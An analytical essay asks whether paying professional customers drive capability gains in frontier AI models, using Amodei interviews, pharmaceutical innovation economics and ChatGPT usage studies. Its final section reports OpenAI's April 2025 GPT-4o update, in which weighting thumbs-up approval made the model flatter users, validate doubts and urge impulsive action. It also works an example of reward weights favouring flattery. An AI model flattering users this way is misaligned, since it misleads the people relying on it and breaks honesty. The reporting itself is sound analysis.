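# Does demand from professional users drive capability gains in frontier AI models?

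## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train these models and are known in the industry as labs. Their customers range from people who ask a free chatbot for recipes to drug companies and software firms that build a model into their own products. It is an open question whether the professionals among these customers cause the models to improve or just buy improvements that would have happened anyway. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks selling to professionals helps improve the models.

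He put the case to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz on the Big Technology Podcast (30 July 2025). In his example, Anthropic improves a model's biochemistry from the level of an undergraduate to that of a PhD student. Perhaps 1% of a consumer chatbot's users would care, he said, and the other 99% could not follow the biochemistry at either level. For Pfizer, he said, it would be the biggest news in the world, and the company "might pay 10 times more". He concluded that a focus on business gives a lab "better incentives to make the models better" and to develop them as far as possible.

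The tenfold figure matters because of the cost of training. In the same interview, Amodei gave a simplified example, warning that the numbers were not Anthropic's. A lab spends $100 million on a model and earns $200 million from it the next year, while spending $1 billion on the successor. If every customer is like Pfizer and pays ten times more for the successor, it brings in $2 billion, twice what the lab spent on training it. If the customers are chatbot users, and only the 1% who care about the improvement pay ten times more, revenue rises from $200 million to just $218 million and the lab loses most of the $1 billion. The example omits that a chatbot company can also grow by adding users or showing advertisements, neither of which depends on users understanding biochemistry.

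Amodei told nearly the same story in mid-2025 to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, on Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint. In that version, a lab spends ten times more on training, the model goes from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, and pharmaceutical companies often say the result is worth about ten times as much to them. Amodei had only supposed this about Pfizer in the earlier version, but here he presented it as something customers say. He named no customer, and Collison had offered the number just before he did, so the tenfold figure is safer to treat as an illustration than as a measurement.

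### How labs train and sell the models

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Amodei calls this learning by imitation. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error. It attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards those that scored well.

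Customer demand can influence reinforcement learning more easily than pretraining. Pretraining improves a model at many things at once, so a drug company or a bank has little to request that is specific to its needs. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to choose the tasks and write the scoring rules, and they can choose tasks that customers pay for. Their choice is limited because some tasks are hard to score reliably. A program can check whether code passes its tests or whether an equation has the right solution, producing a score that researchers call a verifiable reward, but it cannot check as reliably whether a legal memo is persuasive. Amodei told Kantrowitz that models had advanced further on mathematics and code than on more subjective tasks, though he thought this obstacle was temporary.

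Labs offer a basic chatbot for free and charge a flat monthly fee for heavier use and often a better model. They also sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, and usually charge for it by the token, a small unit of text. Amodei said in July 2025 that most of Anthropic's sales came through the API.

How customers pay affects how much revenue a better model brings in. A flat fee ties payment only loosely to use. Kantrowitz told Amodei about a developer who got the equivalent of $6,000 a month in API use from a $200 subscription, and Amodei answered that Anthropic had just tightened its limits. With the API, a customer who finds more work for an improved model pays more without renegotiating the price. Pfizer's tenfold payment would probably have to come from greater use in this way, because Amodei also guessed that the price of the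 most capable models would stay about the same while the value they created rose.

In this argument, a professional user is a person or firm that uses a model for paid skilled work, through any of these channels. A consumer uses a chatbot for private purposes and usually pays little or nothing. The same person can be both. Amodei makes a similar distinction, and his category of business use includes startups, developers and individual power users as well as large companies.

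### Where the argument can break

In the thought experiment the model has already improved before anybody pays. The story therefore illustrates that professionals would reward a better model, and leaves out how the reward produces one. Spelled out, the argument needs four links:

1. Professional users notice when a model gets better at something their work needs.
2. They pay more because of it.
3. Their money, or what they tell the lab, changes what the lab trains next.
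4. That training raises the capability they wanted.

Programmers notice improvements easily, since by Amodei's account they have tried a new coding tool in every imaginable way within two hours of its release. It is less certain that a drug company like the one in his example would notice. On Cheeky Pint, he said large enterprises used only a small part of what existing models could do, because a company of 100,000 people takes a long time to change how it works. He said use could be a hundred times greater even with the models available then. A drug company that has not yet found work for a model at undergraduate level will be in no hurry to get one at PhD level.

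A firm can also notice and value a gain yet pay little for it. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give, so it sets a ceiling on the price. If three labs offer models that are equally good at biochemistry, competition may keep the price well below that ceiling. Amodei himself distinguishes the value a model creates from how the makers of models, chips and applications divide it.

Paying customers can affect training in two distinct ways. Their money can fund a larger training run, and their feedback can show developers what to improve. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, discussed both in a May 2026 podcast interview, which Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment* transcribes. He said that Anthropic does not train on its business customers' data, but that customers report where the model gets stuck and those complaints become targets for training.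 He also said that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of computing power for model development, even when this makes it harder to serve existing customers. Rao justifies the minimum by what enterprises will pay for better models, but a lab that cared only about research would also set one, so the minimum is consistent with more than one theory.

Amodei told Collison that Anthropic probably works on science and biomedicine more than their immediate profitability would justify, because it thinks the work is worthwhile. This weakens his example, because if Claude, Anthropic's model, becomes better at biochemistry, Pfizer's money is only one possible cause.

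The training then has to succeed. Strong customer demand for sound experimental designs does not give a lab a rule for scoring them, and a lab can spend heavily on a capability without getting it.

### Speed and direction

The word "better" in Amodei's conclusion covers two claims. The claim about speed is that frontier models improve sooner, or further, because professionals pay for them. The claim about direction is that professional demand decides which abilities improve most. Either could be true without the other. If demand for coding leads a lab to move existing researchers onto programming, the direction changes but the overall pace may not. If the revenue pays for a larger pretraining run, the model improves across the board, so demand has increased speed without changing direction.

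The speed claim would be weaker if labs that earn most of their income from consumer chatbots improved their models as fast as labs that earn most of theirs from businesses. It would also be weaker if a lab's pace of improvement stayed the same while its income shifted from consumers to businesses, or if investors and parent companies had paid for the decisive training runs regardless of sales.

Large gains in abilities that hardly anyone paid for would also count against the direction claim, as would little progress in the fields where customers offered the most money. Similar strengths in models from labs with very different customers might count against it too, but they would be harder to interpret because a lab can copy whatever earns money for a rival. Coding is a poor test by itself. Customers pay well for it and programs can score it, so we would expect models to be good at it whether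 demand or ease of training drove the gains.

In February 2026, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that over the previous three years the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". Anthropic had no product on sale at the start of that period. If his forecast from that time was roughly right about the pace, customers seem to have influenced the direction of progress more than its speed. This inference is weak because he may have assumed that revenue would pay for bigger models, and because a year or two is a wide margin in this field.

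### How the claim has changed

Amodei has defended the business focus several times since July 2025, and his reasons have shifted. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said that Anthropic did not have to do "code reds". This was a jibe at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared one that week and moved staff onto ChatGPT and image generation in response to Google's latest AI, according to Drew's *Anthropic’s CEO Says He Doesn’t Do ‘Code Reds’*. Amodei attributed the intensity of that contest to both rivals' focus on consumers, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic ‘Doesn’t Do Code Reds’*. In PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*, a trade-press report of the same session, he says that enterprises care less about viral features than about reliable systems for high-value work. His argument here, that business customers keep a lab from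 being distracted, is about what a lab works on and only indirectly about how fast its models improve.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei again described Anthropic on CNBC as largely an enterprise company, according to the episode notes for Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026). By then, a moral argument for selling to businesses was becoming more common. Chiang's *Read With Me*, a listener's notes on a Wall Street Journal interview at the same forum, reports him saying that consumer AI tends to maximise engagement, produce slop and depend on advertising, and that selling to businesses helps Anthropic avoid some of those conflicts.

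In June 2026 Emily Chang asked Dario Amodei whether the bet on coding and enterprise had been a values decision or a business decision. His reply, in Bloomberg's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), was mostly about values. He said that a company whose business model conflicts with its values ends up betraying them or becoming irrelevant, and that advertising rewards a company for every minute of attention it can hold, whereas curing diseases and making energy cheaper mean working with enterprise customers. He still mentioned drug companies, but not the PhD student or the claim that business customers give a lab more reason to make its models smarter. The shorter broadcast version, Bloomberg's *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), includes a condensed version of the same reply.

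The older claim still had support elsewhere in the company. A month earlier Rao had called it a core thesis of Anthropic's business that the returns to frontier intelligence are extremely high, "especially in enterprise", whereas consumers less often push a model to its limits. His idea of a smarter model was also broader than the one in the biochemistry example, and included working through longer tasks, using software tools, and finishing in a day what an equally able worker would finish in a week. His interviewer, who hosts an investment podcast and so is not a typical chatbot user, had just said that even as a consumer he switched to each new model as soon as it came out.

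Before 2026, Amodei had already made the moral argument, telling Kantrowitz that selling to businesses might be "a more positive business". It has since moved from an afterthought to the main reason. It needs different evidence from the claim about capability gains, because business customers could keep a lab away from addictive video feeds without speeding up progress.

Amodei is also an interested party. He runs a company that sells mainly to businesses, and he said in December 2025 that they brought in about 80% of its revenue. If such companies build better models, that is a reason to invest in his. His reasoning may also have come after the strategy. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes him as saying that when Anthropic started "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money", and Kantrowitz's written profile in Big Technology (2025) places the choice of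 business customers around the company's second year, when ChatGPT appeared. The argument could still be right even if he arrived at it later, but it needs support from someone without a stake in it.

Economists call Amodei's kind of explanation demand-pull, meaning that what buyers want determines which innovations companies make. The rival explanation, supply-push, is that technical possibility determines them. On this view, labs would build the same models whoever paid, because bigger training runs reliably produce better models and investors will fund them in the hope of profits from any source. Customers then buy the resulting models, and the abilities that improve fastest are those a program can score.

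Amodei's own account of what could stop progress fits this rival view fairly well. He told Kantrowitz there was a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years. He named shortages of data and computing power as possible causes, but did not mention a shortage of customers.

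## How willingness to pay decides which improvements a company makes

Amodei's biochemistry example compares a percentage of chatbot users with a multiple of one drug company's bill. To see which of the two gives a lab more reason to improve its model, we have to turn both into money. For each group of buyers, the lab multiplies the number of buyers by the extra amount each will pay for the improvement. It then adds up the groups and subtracts the cost:

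yearly gain = (buyers in group 1 × extra each pays) + (buyers in group 2 × extra each pays) + … − yearly cost of the improvement

"Extra" means beyond what the lab would have earned without the improvement, so it includes fees from customers who would otherwise have left for a rival.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A lab has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, or $240 a year. It makes its model better at biochemistry, and 1% of the subscribers notice and would pay double. Those 100,000 people would add $24 million a year. The lab also has a drug company as a customer, which spends $5 million a year and would pay ten times as much for the improved model, adding $45 million. The improvement therefore brings in more new revenue from one drug company than from 10 million subscribers, and Amodei's argument depends on this kind of result.

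If the lab has 50 million subscribers instead, the 1% who notice are 500,000 people, and they add $120 million. The drug company still adds $45 million, so the lab would need three such companies to outweigh the subscribers. With one drug company, the two amounts are equal at just under 19 million subscribers. The percentages are the same in both cases, so working out which improvement earns more also requires the number of buyers and what each one already spends.

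### Charging the buyers who care

In the example, the lab could charge double to exactly the 1% of chatbot subscribers who noticed the improvement. A company that charges everyone the same price can't do that, so it would earn less from the improvement than the lab in the example.

Economists call a buyer marginal if a slightly higher price would make them leave. The other buyers are inframarginal, meaning they would pay more than they do. When a company with a single price improves its product, it can raise the price by whatever the improvement is worth to the marginal buyer before it starts to lose customers. In the example, the marginal subscriber probably wants recipes and holiday plans and would pay nothing for better biochemistry. The price therefore stays at $20, the 100,000 enthusiasts get a better model at no extra charge, and the company collects none of the $24 million.

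Spence (1975), in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation*, analysed how a monopoly chooses its product's quality as well as its price. He argued that the market fails because prices can't show how much quality is worth to inframarginal buyers, those who would still buy at a higher price. To correct this, a regulator would need to know how much buyers value quality on average, which is hard to find out. No AI lab is a monopolist, but the same reasoning applies to any seller with some control over its price. Charging everyone a single price can also encourage improvements. If the subscribers closest to cancelling are the ones who care about science, the lab has a strong reason to make its model better at science.

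A lab that negotiates with a drug company avoids the problem, because it can base the price on what the improvement is worth to that customer. A lab with millions of subscribers can partly avoid it by selling several versions at different prices. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, worked out how a monopolist would design such a range when it knows how tastes vary in the population but can't tell which buyer is which. It offers everyone the same versions at the same prices, and buyers choose according to their tastes.

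Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a casual user values a basic model at $20 a month and an advanced one at $25, while a professional values them at $60 and $200. If the basic model costs $20, a professional gets $40 more in value than they pay for it, so the lab can't charge more than $160 for the advanced one. Now suppose the lab makes the basic model worse, so that it is worth $15 to the casual user and $30 to the professional. The lab has to cut the basic price to $15, but a professional now gets only $15 more in value than they pay for it, so the advanced price can rise to $185. With one casual user per professional, the lab's revenue from the pair rises from $180 to $200. With ten, its revenue from the group of eleven falls from $360 to $335, so making the basic model that much worse is a mistake.

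In Mussa and Rosen's theory, a seller always profits from making the cheap version somewhat worse. The seller lowers its quality only slightly when many buyers value quality less, and may stop serving those buyers when there are few of them. The buyers who value quality most get the same quality as they would in a competitive market. A widening gap between a lab's cheap and expensive tiers is therefore poor evidence that professionals have pushed up the quality of the best model, since the lab could produce the same gap by holding back the cheap one.

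### Ten times the cost for ten times the revenue

So far the improvement has been a fixed thing with a fixed cost. Labs also have to decide how large a training run to pay for. Amodei's claim on Cheeky Pint, that ten times the training cost makes a model worth about ten times as much to a drug company, bears on this more directly. We can write the relation as

revenue = k × cost^β

where k sets the overall scale and β says how fast revenue grows with training cost. When cost rises by 1%, revenue rises by about β%. In Amodei's illustration, the $100 million model earns $200 million. If ten times the cost brings ten times the revenue, then β is 1 and k is 2, and every model earns twice what it cost. If buyers will pay only three times as much for a model that cost ten times more, β is about 0.48, the power to which 10 must be raised to give 3.

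| Training cost | Revenue if buyers pay ten times as much (β = 1) | Revenue if buyers pay three times as much (β ≈ 0.48) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| $1 billion | $2 billion | $600 million |
| $10 billion | $20 billion | $1.8 billion |

With the less eager buyers, the $1 billion model loses $400 million, even though customers pay three times as much for it as for the previous one. To break even, the lab needs them to pay five times as much, which makes β about 0.70. But the next model costs $10 billion, and at the same β it earns only $5 billion. Whenever β is below 1, training runs beyond some size lose money.

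A lab should stop well before that point, once an extra dollar of training would bring in less than a dollar of revenue. Starting from the $100 million model, 1% more training costs $1 million and raises the $200 million in revenue by β%. If β is 0.48, the increase is about $950,000, so the lab would do slightly better with a smaller model. If β is 1, the increase is $2 million, and the lab should keep training larger models until something other than demand stops it.

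Amodei called his figures a "cartoonish cartoon example" and left out the cost of running the model for customers. If that cost takes up half of the revenue, a lab with β equal to 1 only breaks even, at every size.

Amodei's argument for a β near 1, which he gave on Cheeky Pint, is an analogy without measurements. He thinks models improve so steadily as labs train larger ones because they learn more and more of a long tail of rare patterns. He sees a similar long-tailed pattern in how companies are organised, and said that improving a model feels like climbing a distribution of value. β also probably differs between kinds of work. In the same conversation, he said nearly all customer service calls are about one of ten things, each put a little differently. Once a model handles those ten things well, a call centre has little reason to pay ten times more for a more capable one. A drug company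 looking for new molecules might have reason to keep paying that much more for better models for much longer.

The other term, k, depends on how good the lab's researchers and engineers are. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), Amodei recalled Anthropic's pitch to its early investors that it might do for $100 million what others could do for a billion. With that saving, the model for the buyers who would pay only three times as much still earns $600 million but costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, so a $400 million loss becomes a $500 million profit. A lab can therefore move from one generation to the next by training more cheaply, even if people will pay no more than before for a given improvement.

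### How strongly markets steer drug development

Nobody has published good measurements of β for AI models. Economists have measured a related quantity for companies that sell drugs, which is how much the number of new drugs of a given type rises when the market for that type grows. They report it as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of new drugs that results from a 1% change in market size. This elasticity measures how customers' money leads to new products, whereas β measures how spending on a product brings in money from customers.

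The effect of sales on drug research is hard to measure because research also affects sales. A good new drug creates sales, so the two would rise together even if companies ignored the market when they chose projects. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the ageing of the American baby boomers, which drug companies did not cause. They sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a household survey from the late 1990s to estimate how much each age group spent on each category. They held that spending pattern fixed and let only the size and income of each age group change between 1970 and 2000. This gave them a potential market size for each category that was unaffected by better drugs arriving. They then counted approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration.

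As the baby boomers reached middle age, approvals shifted towards the drugs that middle-aged people use. A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 6% more new drugs, many of them generics. Without generics, the increase was about 4%, and for drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market it was between 4% and 6%. These increases are large partly because potential market size varies less than actual sales. In another dataset, Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1% rise in the potential market was associated with roughly a 4% rise in actual sales, so the number of new drugs rose about in proportion to actual sales.

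A later estimate is much lower. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, put the elasticity at 0.23, so a market 10% larger brings about 2.3% more new drugs. On average, it took $2.5 billion of additional revenue to support one new chemical entity, a drug based on a new compound. They used sales data from 14 countries for 1997 to 2007, while Acemoglu and Linn's main results use only US data. Because new drugs can themselves increase revenue, they used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases.

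Dubois and colleagues gave several explanations for an elasticity below 1. Competition cuts the profit on each drug as more enter a market, companies may duplicate one another's research, and the easier discoveries run out. Acemoglu and Linn's theory leaves out the effect of competition because it assumes that each new drug takes over the whole market from the last one. Dubois and colleagues objected that real drugs for the same disease usually share the market, since they differ in side effects and suit different patients. They also noted that most earlier estimates for new drugs were around 0.5, which makes Acemoglu and Linn's 2004 result the outlier.

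If both estimates held over a very wide range, a tenfold increase in sales would bring ten times as many new drugs by Acemoglu and Linn's estimate, but only about 1.7 times as many by that of Dubois and colleagues. Neither study covered a change that large, so the comparison only illustrates how far apart the estimates are. Both studies found a positive effect, which supports Amodei's argument by showing that a research-heavy industry develops more new products for markets with more paying customers.

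Drug companies could also predict this demand. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, and Acemoglu and Linn concluded that companies were responding to market changes 10 to 20 years ahead. The number of forty-year-olds today is a good guide to how many sixty-year-olds there will be in 20 years. AI labs have nothing as reliable for predicting what banks will pay for a model that doesn't exist yet.

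The effect of demand can also depend on the stage of research. In 2006 the United States began subsidising prescription drugs for elderly and disabled people through a programme called Medicare Part D. Dubois and colleagues cite a study in which each 1% increase in market size from the programme led to 2.8% more early clinical trials, though more trials need not mean proportionately more successful drugs. But Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research, the science that drug development draws on, in the decade after the programme began. Similarly, AI customers may have little influence on the research that makes new kinds of model possible.

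### Demand-pull and supply-push

The drug studies belong to an older dispute about whether demand-pull or supply-push explains innovation. In the 1960s the economist Jacob Schmookler found that invention was correlated with sales, and argued that sales were mostly the cause. By the late 1970s several studies of individual firms had reached similar conclusions. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed these studies in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* and objected mainly that they used the word "demand" too loosely. Researchers would find that a successful innovation met a need and count that need as its cause.

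Nearly every successful innovation meets a need, so meeting a need is not evidence that demand caused it. People also need many things that nobody knows how to make, and a need that has existed for decades can't explain why an invention arrived in a particular year. To show that demand was the cause, a study has to show that buyers became willing to pay more for the same thing and that the innovation followed. If the product got better or cheaper first and buyers then bought more of it, the cause was on the supply side.

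Employers would have paid well in 1995 for a program that wrote reliable software, but none appeared. Their spending rose once there was something worth buying. That customers wanted better coding models and then got them is therefore weak evidence that their demand caused the improvement. Acemoglu and Linn's study of drug development is much less exposed to this problem, because an ageing population changes the demand for drugs without changing the chemistry. AI has no obvious equivalent. Nearly every large jump in what professionals spend on models has coincided with a jump in what the models can do, which makes it very hard to tell which caused the other.

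The two explanations are also compatible. In Acemoglu and Linn's theory, with interest rates close to zero, the number of new drugs of a given type is proportional to the size of the market multiplied by the productivity of research on that type. If some diseases are far easier to make progress on than others, that difference can outweigh differences in market size, and most new drugs will be for the easier diseases. Acemoglu and Linn treat the relative weight of the two factors as an empirical question, and the data have not settled it in general. *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reviewed the research on this question and judged it inconclusive overall.

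### One training run for every buyer

The same training run of a frontier model serves a drug company, a bank and a person asking for recipes, so an improvement that one group pays for is available to the others at no extra training cost. By contrast, a drug company's spending on a gout treatment does nothing for people with asthma. The AI lab still needs computing power to answer each request, and it can reserve its best model for those who pay.

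Mussa and Rosen's theory doesn't fit this case well because it assumes that each version has its own cost. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) instead assumes that the seller pays once to develop the best version and can then copy it or produce worse versions for free, as a software company does when it switches off features for cheaper subscriptions. The paper is about digital goods in general, and its assumption of free copying is only roughly true of AI models.

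In their theory, the seller invests too little in its best version. It charges every buyer of that version the same price, so it can raise the price only by what the buyer who values an improvement least would pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies use a lab's best model, and an improvement is worth $45 million a year to one drug company and $100,000 to each of the others. The lab can raise the price by $100,000 and earn $100 million. If the improvement costs $120 million, the lab won't make it, although it is worth nearly $145 million to customers. Charging by use, as labs do through the API, narrows the gap between what an improvement earns the lab and what it is worth to customers.

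The number of buyers matters more in Dall'Ara and Sartori's model than in Mussa and Rosen's. Development costs the same however many people use the result, so a larger market leads the seller to develop a better top version. When sellers compete in this model, they end up giving away any quality that a rival can match, so only the leader earns anything, and all of them invest less in the top version than a monopolist would. Such results depend on assumptions about buyers. In *Product diversity under monopoly*, de Meza (1997) showed that a mild change to Mussa and Rosen's assumption about preferences can reverse their result, so that a monopoly offers higher-quality varieties than a competitive industry would.

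A shared training run also complicates Amodei's conclusion that a focus on business gives a lab better incentives. In the first example, an improvement was worth an extra $24 million from 10 million subscribers and an extra $45 million from a drug company. If it costs $60 million a year, a lab that sells only to consumers or only to the drug company won't make it, but a lab that sells to both will, because it earns $69 million. On this arithmetic, the lab with the most kinds of customer has the strongest incentive, provided it can charge each of them. A focus on business would do better only if serving consumers hindered the improvement, for example by drawing researchers and computing power into work that does nothing for the model's biochemistry.

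The same arithmetic favours improvements that many buyers can use. Suppose the lab has 200 corporate customers, each spending $5 million a year, and can make the model more reliable at long tasks of every kind. If each customer pays just 10% more for that, the lab earns an extra $100 million, over twice what it gets from the drug company's tenfold payment for biochemistry. A lab that cared only about profit would work on reliability first, unless biochemistry were much cheaper to improve.

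## What ordinary chatbot users notice and reward

Amodei guessed that about 1% of chatbot users would care about better biochemistry. Testing that guess requires separating whether users notice an improvement, whether they benefit from it, and whether they pay more because of it. Someone who gets a more accurate answer about mixing two medicines benefits even if the old answer would have looked just as convincing. Someone who enjoys a more flattering chatbot has noticed a change that may be bad for them. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so OpenAI may earn no more from them even when they notice and benefit from an improvement.

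### What people ask ChatGPT to do

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of chatbot use, comes mostly from OpenAI researchers. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025. To protect privacy, nobody read the messages. Software removed identifying details, and a language model then sorted each message by topic and purpose, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The sample excluded company accounts, users who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

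In June 2024, 47% of ChatGPT messages seemed to be for paid work, and a year later 27% did. Work use still more than tripled over that year, from 213 million messages a day to 716 million, but non-work use grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion. New users explain little of this shift, because long-time users also moved towards non-work use.

Chatterji and colleagues found that nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Programming made up 4.2%, mathematical calculation 3% and data analysis 0.4%. They contrast the programming share with an earlier finding that 33% of work-related conversations with Claude were about coding. The share of technical questions in ChatGPT had fallen from 12% to about 5% in a year, perhaps because programmers had moved to the API and to coding agents. If so, the people best placed to notice technical gains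 have been leaving the chatbot, and those who remain look more like the users Amodei described.

The data can't confirm the 1% figure. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together make up nearly 8% of messages, and requests for tutoring or teaching another 10%. A more capable model could give visibly better answers to many of these. But biochemistry is a much narrower subject, and a share of messages is different from a share of people, since someone who asks for recipes all month may need help with statistics once. The data do fit a looser version of the claim, that most requests to a chatbot would get much the same answer if the model became an expert in science.

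In the same data, the professional users on these plans seem less demanding than Pfizer. About 40% of their work messages are for help with writing, and in two-thirds of writing requests across the whole sample, users want ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supply. A manager can easily tell whether an edited email is better, but editing it doesn't require PhD-level knowledge.

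OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that the balance between work and private use stayed "in line with past trends" in the first quarter of 2026. By August, more than a billion people were using ChatGPT, and their fastest-growing use was multimedia, which includes making and analysing images. Multimedia's share of messages rose after the release of a new image generator in April and reached 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). These figures exclude company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) warns.

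Something similar had happened a year earlier, in April 2025, when ChatGPT gained new image-generation abilities. Chatterji and colleagues found that multimedia messages jumped that month and then settled well above their old level. Consumers responded within weeks because anyone can see that a picture has improved. Amodei's example leaves out such gains because few people can judge its subject.

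People may also respond to better models by using them more, even if they can't say what improved. The earliest ChatGPT users sent fewer messages during 2023, but their use began to grow again in late 2024 and later reached a new high. Chatterji and colleagues think use grew in every group of users both because the models improved and because people slowly found new uses for them. The earliest users had already had two years to find uses, so better models seem the more likely reason for them, though new features such as web search arrived around the same time.

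Newer users may mostly be learning what the chatbot can do. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). An extra message from a free user uses OpenAI's computing power but brings in money only if it helps to sell a subscription or an advertisement.

### Few people chose the smarter model

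Before August 2025, subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, could choose among several models. The default, GPT-4o, answered quickly. Others were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and do better on difficult mathematics, science and code. That month, OpenAI released GPT-5, which combined both kinds of model with a router, software that decided which kind should answer each question.

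Three days after the launch, Altman said the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from less than 1% to 7%. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who posted the figures on his blog, remarked on how few people had used the old menu to get a better model.

The figure for Plus subscribers before the launch is the most useful of the four, because they could switch to a reasoning model at no extra charge. On a typical day, 93% of them did not use one. Free users' low starting share probably reflects access more than preference, since Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 was the first reasoning model OpenAI had offered them.

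The 7% is a daily figure, so the share of subscribers who ever used a reasoning model could be much higher. If everyone who used one picked it exactly once a week, 7% a day would add up to 49% of subscribers. Some people must also have avoided these models because they were slow or because the names on the menu were unclear. The rise to 24% is even harder to interpret because the router now sent many people to a reasoning model they had not asked for.

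GPT-5's launch came close to testing Amodei's example. Eight days after Amodei's interview with Kantrowitz appeared, Altman told journalists that using GPT-5 felt like talking to "a PhD-level expert in any topic", and OpenAI released it to everyone, including free users. Many users wanted the old model back. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) described users mourning models that had served them as therapists and friends.

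OpenAI gave way the day after the launch, when Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025) reports that within a week OpenAI had brought back more of the older models, let people choose between fast answers and longer reasoning, and begun work on an update to make GPT-5 "warmer".

This reaction supports Amodei's view that many consumers care more about other things than about expertise. But the evidence is harder to interpret because the router failed for part of the first day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result, so some of the people who complained may have noticed that they were getting worse answers. It is also unclear how many of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users shared these complaints. By early 2026 the newer GPT-5.2 was the most popular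 choice, and OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

OpenAI's next decision about the router may be better evidence than the complaints. In December 2025 it stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan, to a reasoning model. Their questions went by default to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* described this as a bet that people wouldn't notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argued that people have learned to treat a fast answer as a good one, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise.

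OpenAI had a more capable model ready for these users' harder questions, but evidently decided that sending the questions to it automatically wasn't worth the cost or the wait. This is better evidence for Amodei's claim than his own example, because OpenAI competes with him and was deciding what to do for hundreds of millions of real users. Still, OpenAI was deciding who should get a capability it had already built, and it went on developing reasoning models after it stopped sending free users to them by default.

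### How users' approval enters training

Free users can influence a model because labs record their reactions and can train on them. OpenAI did this in an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and the model became so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them.

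To update a chatbot, OpenAI trains a pretrained model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer the model writes. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

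An example with made-up scores shows how such a signal can change the result. Someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model tries two answers. The one that points out the flaw scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while the one that praises the plan scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval counts for a tenth of the total, the candid answer scores higher, 0.86 to 0.64, and training pushes the model towards candour. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.70. Once approval counts for more than 40% of the total, training favours the flattering answer, even though nobody at the lab has asked for flattery.

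OpenAI is more tentative about the real case, in which the same update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks were therefore a likely cause, but probably not the only one.

Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. It sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

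The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, partly from user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

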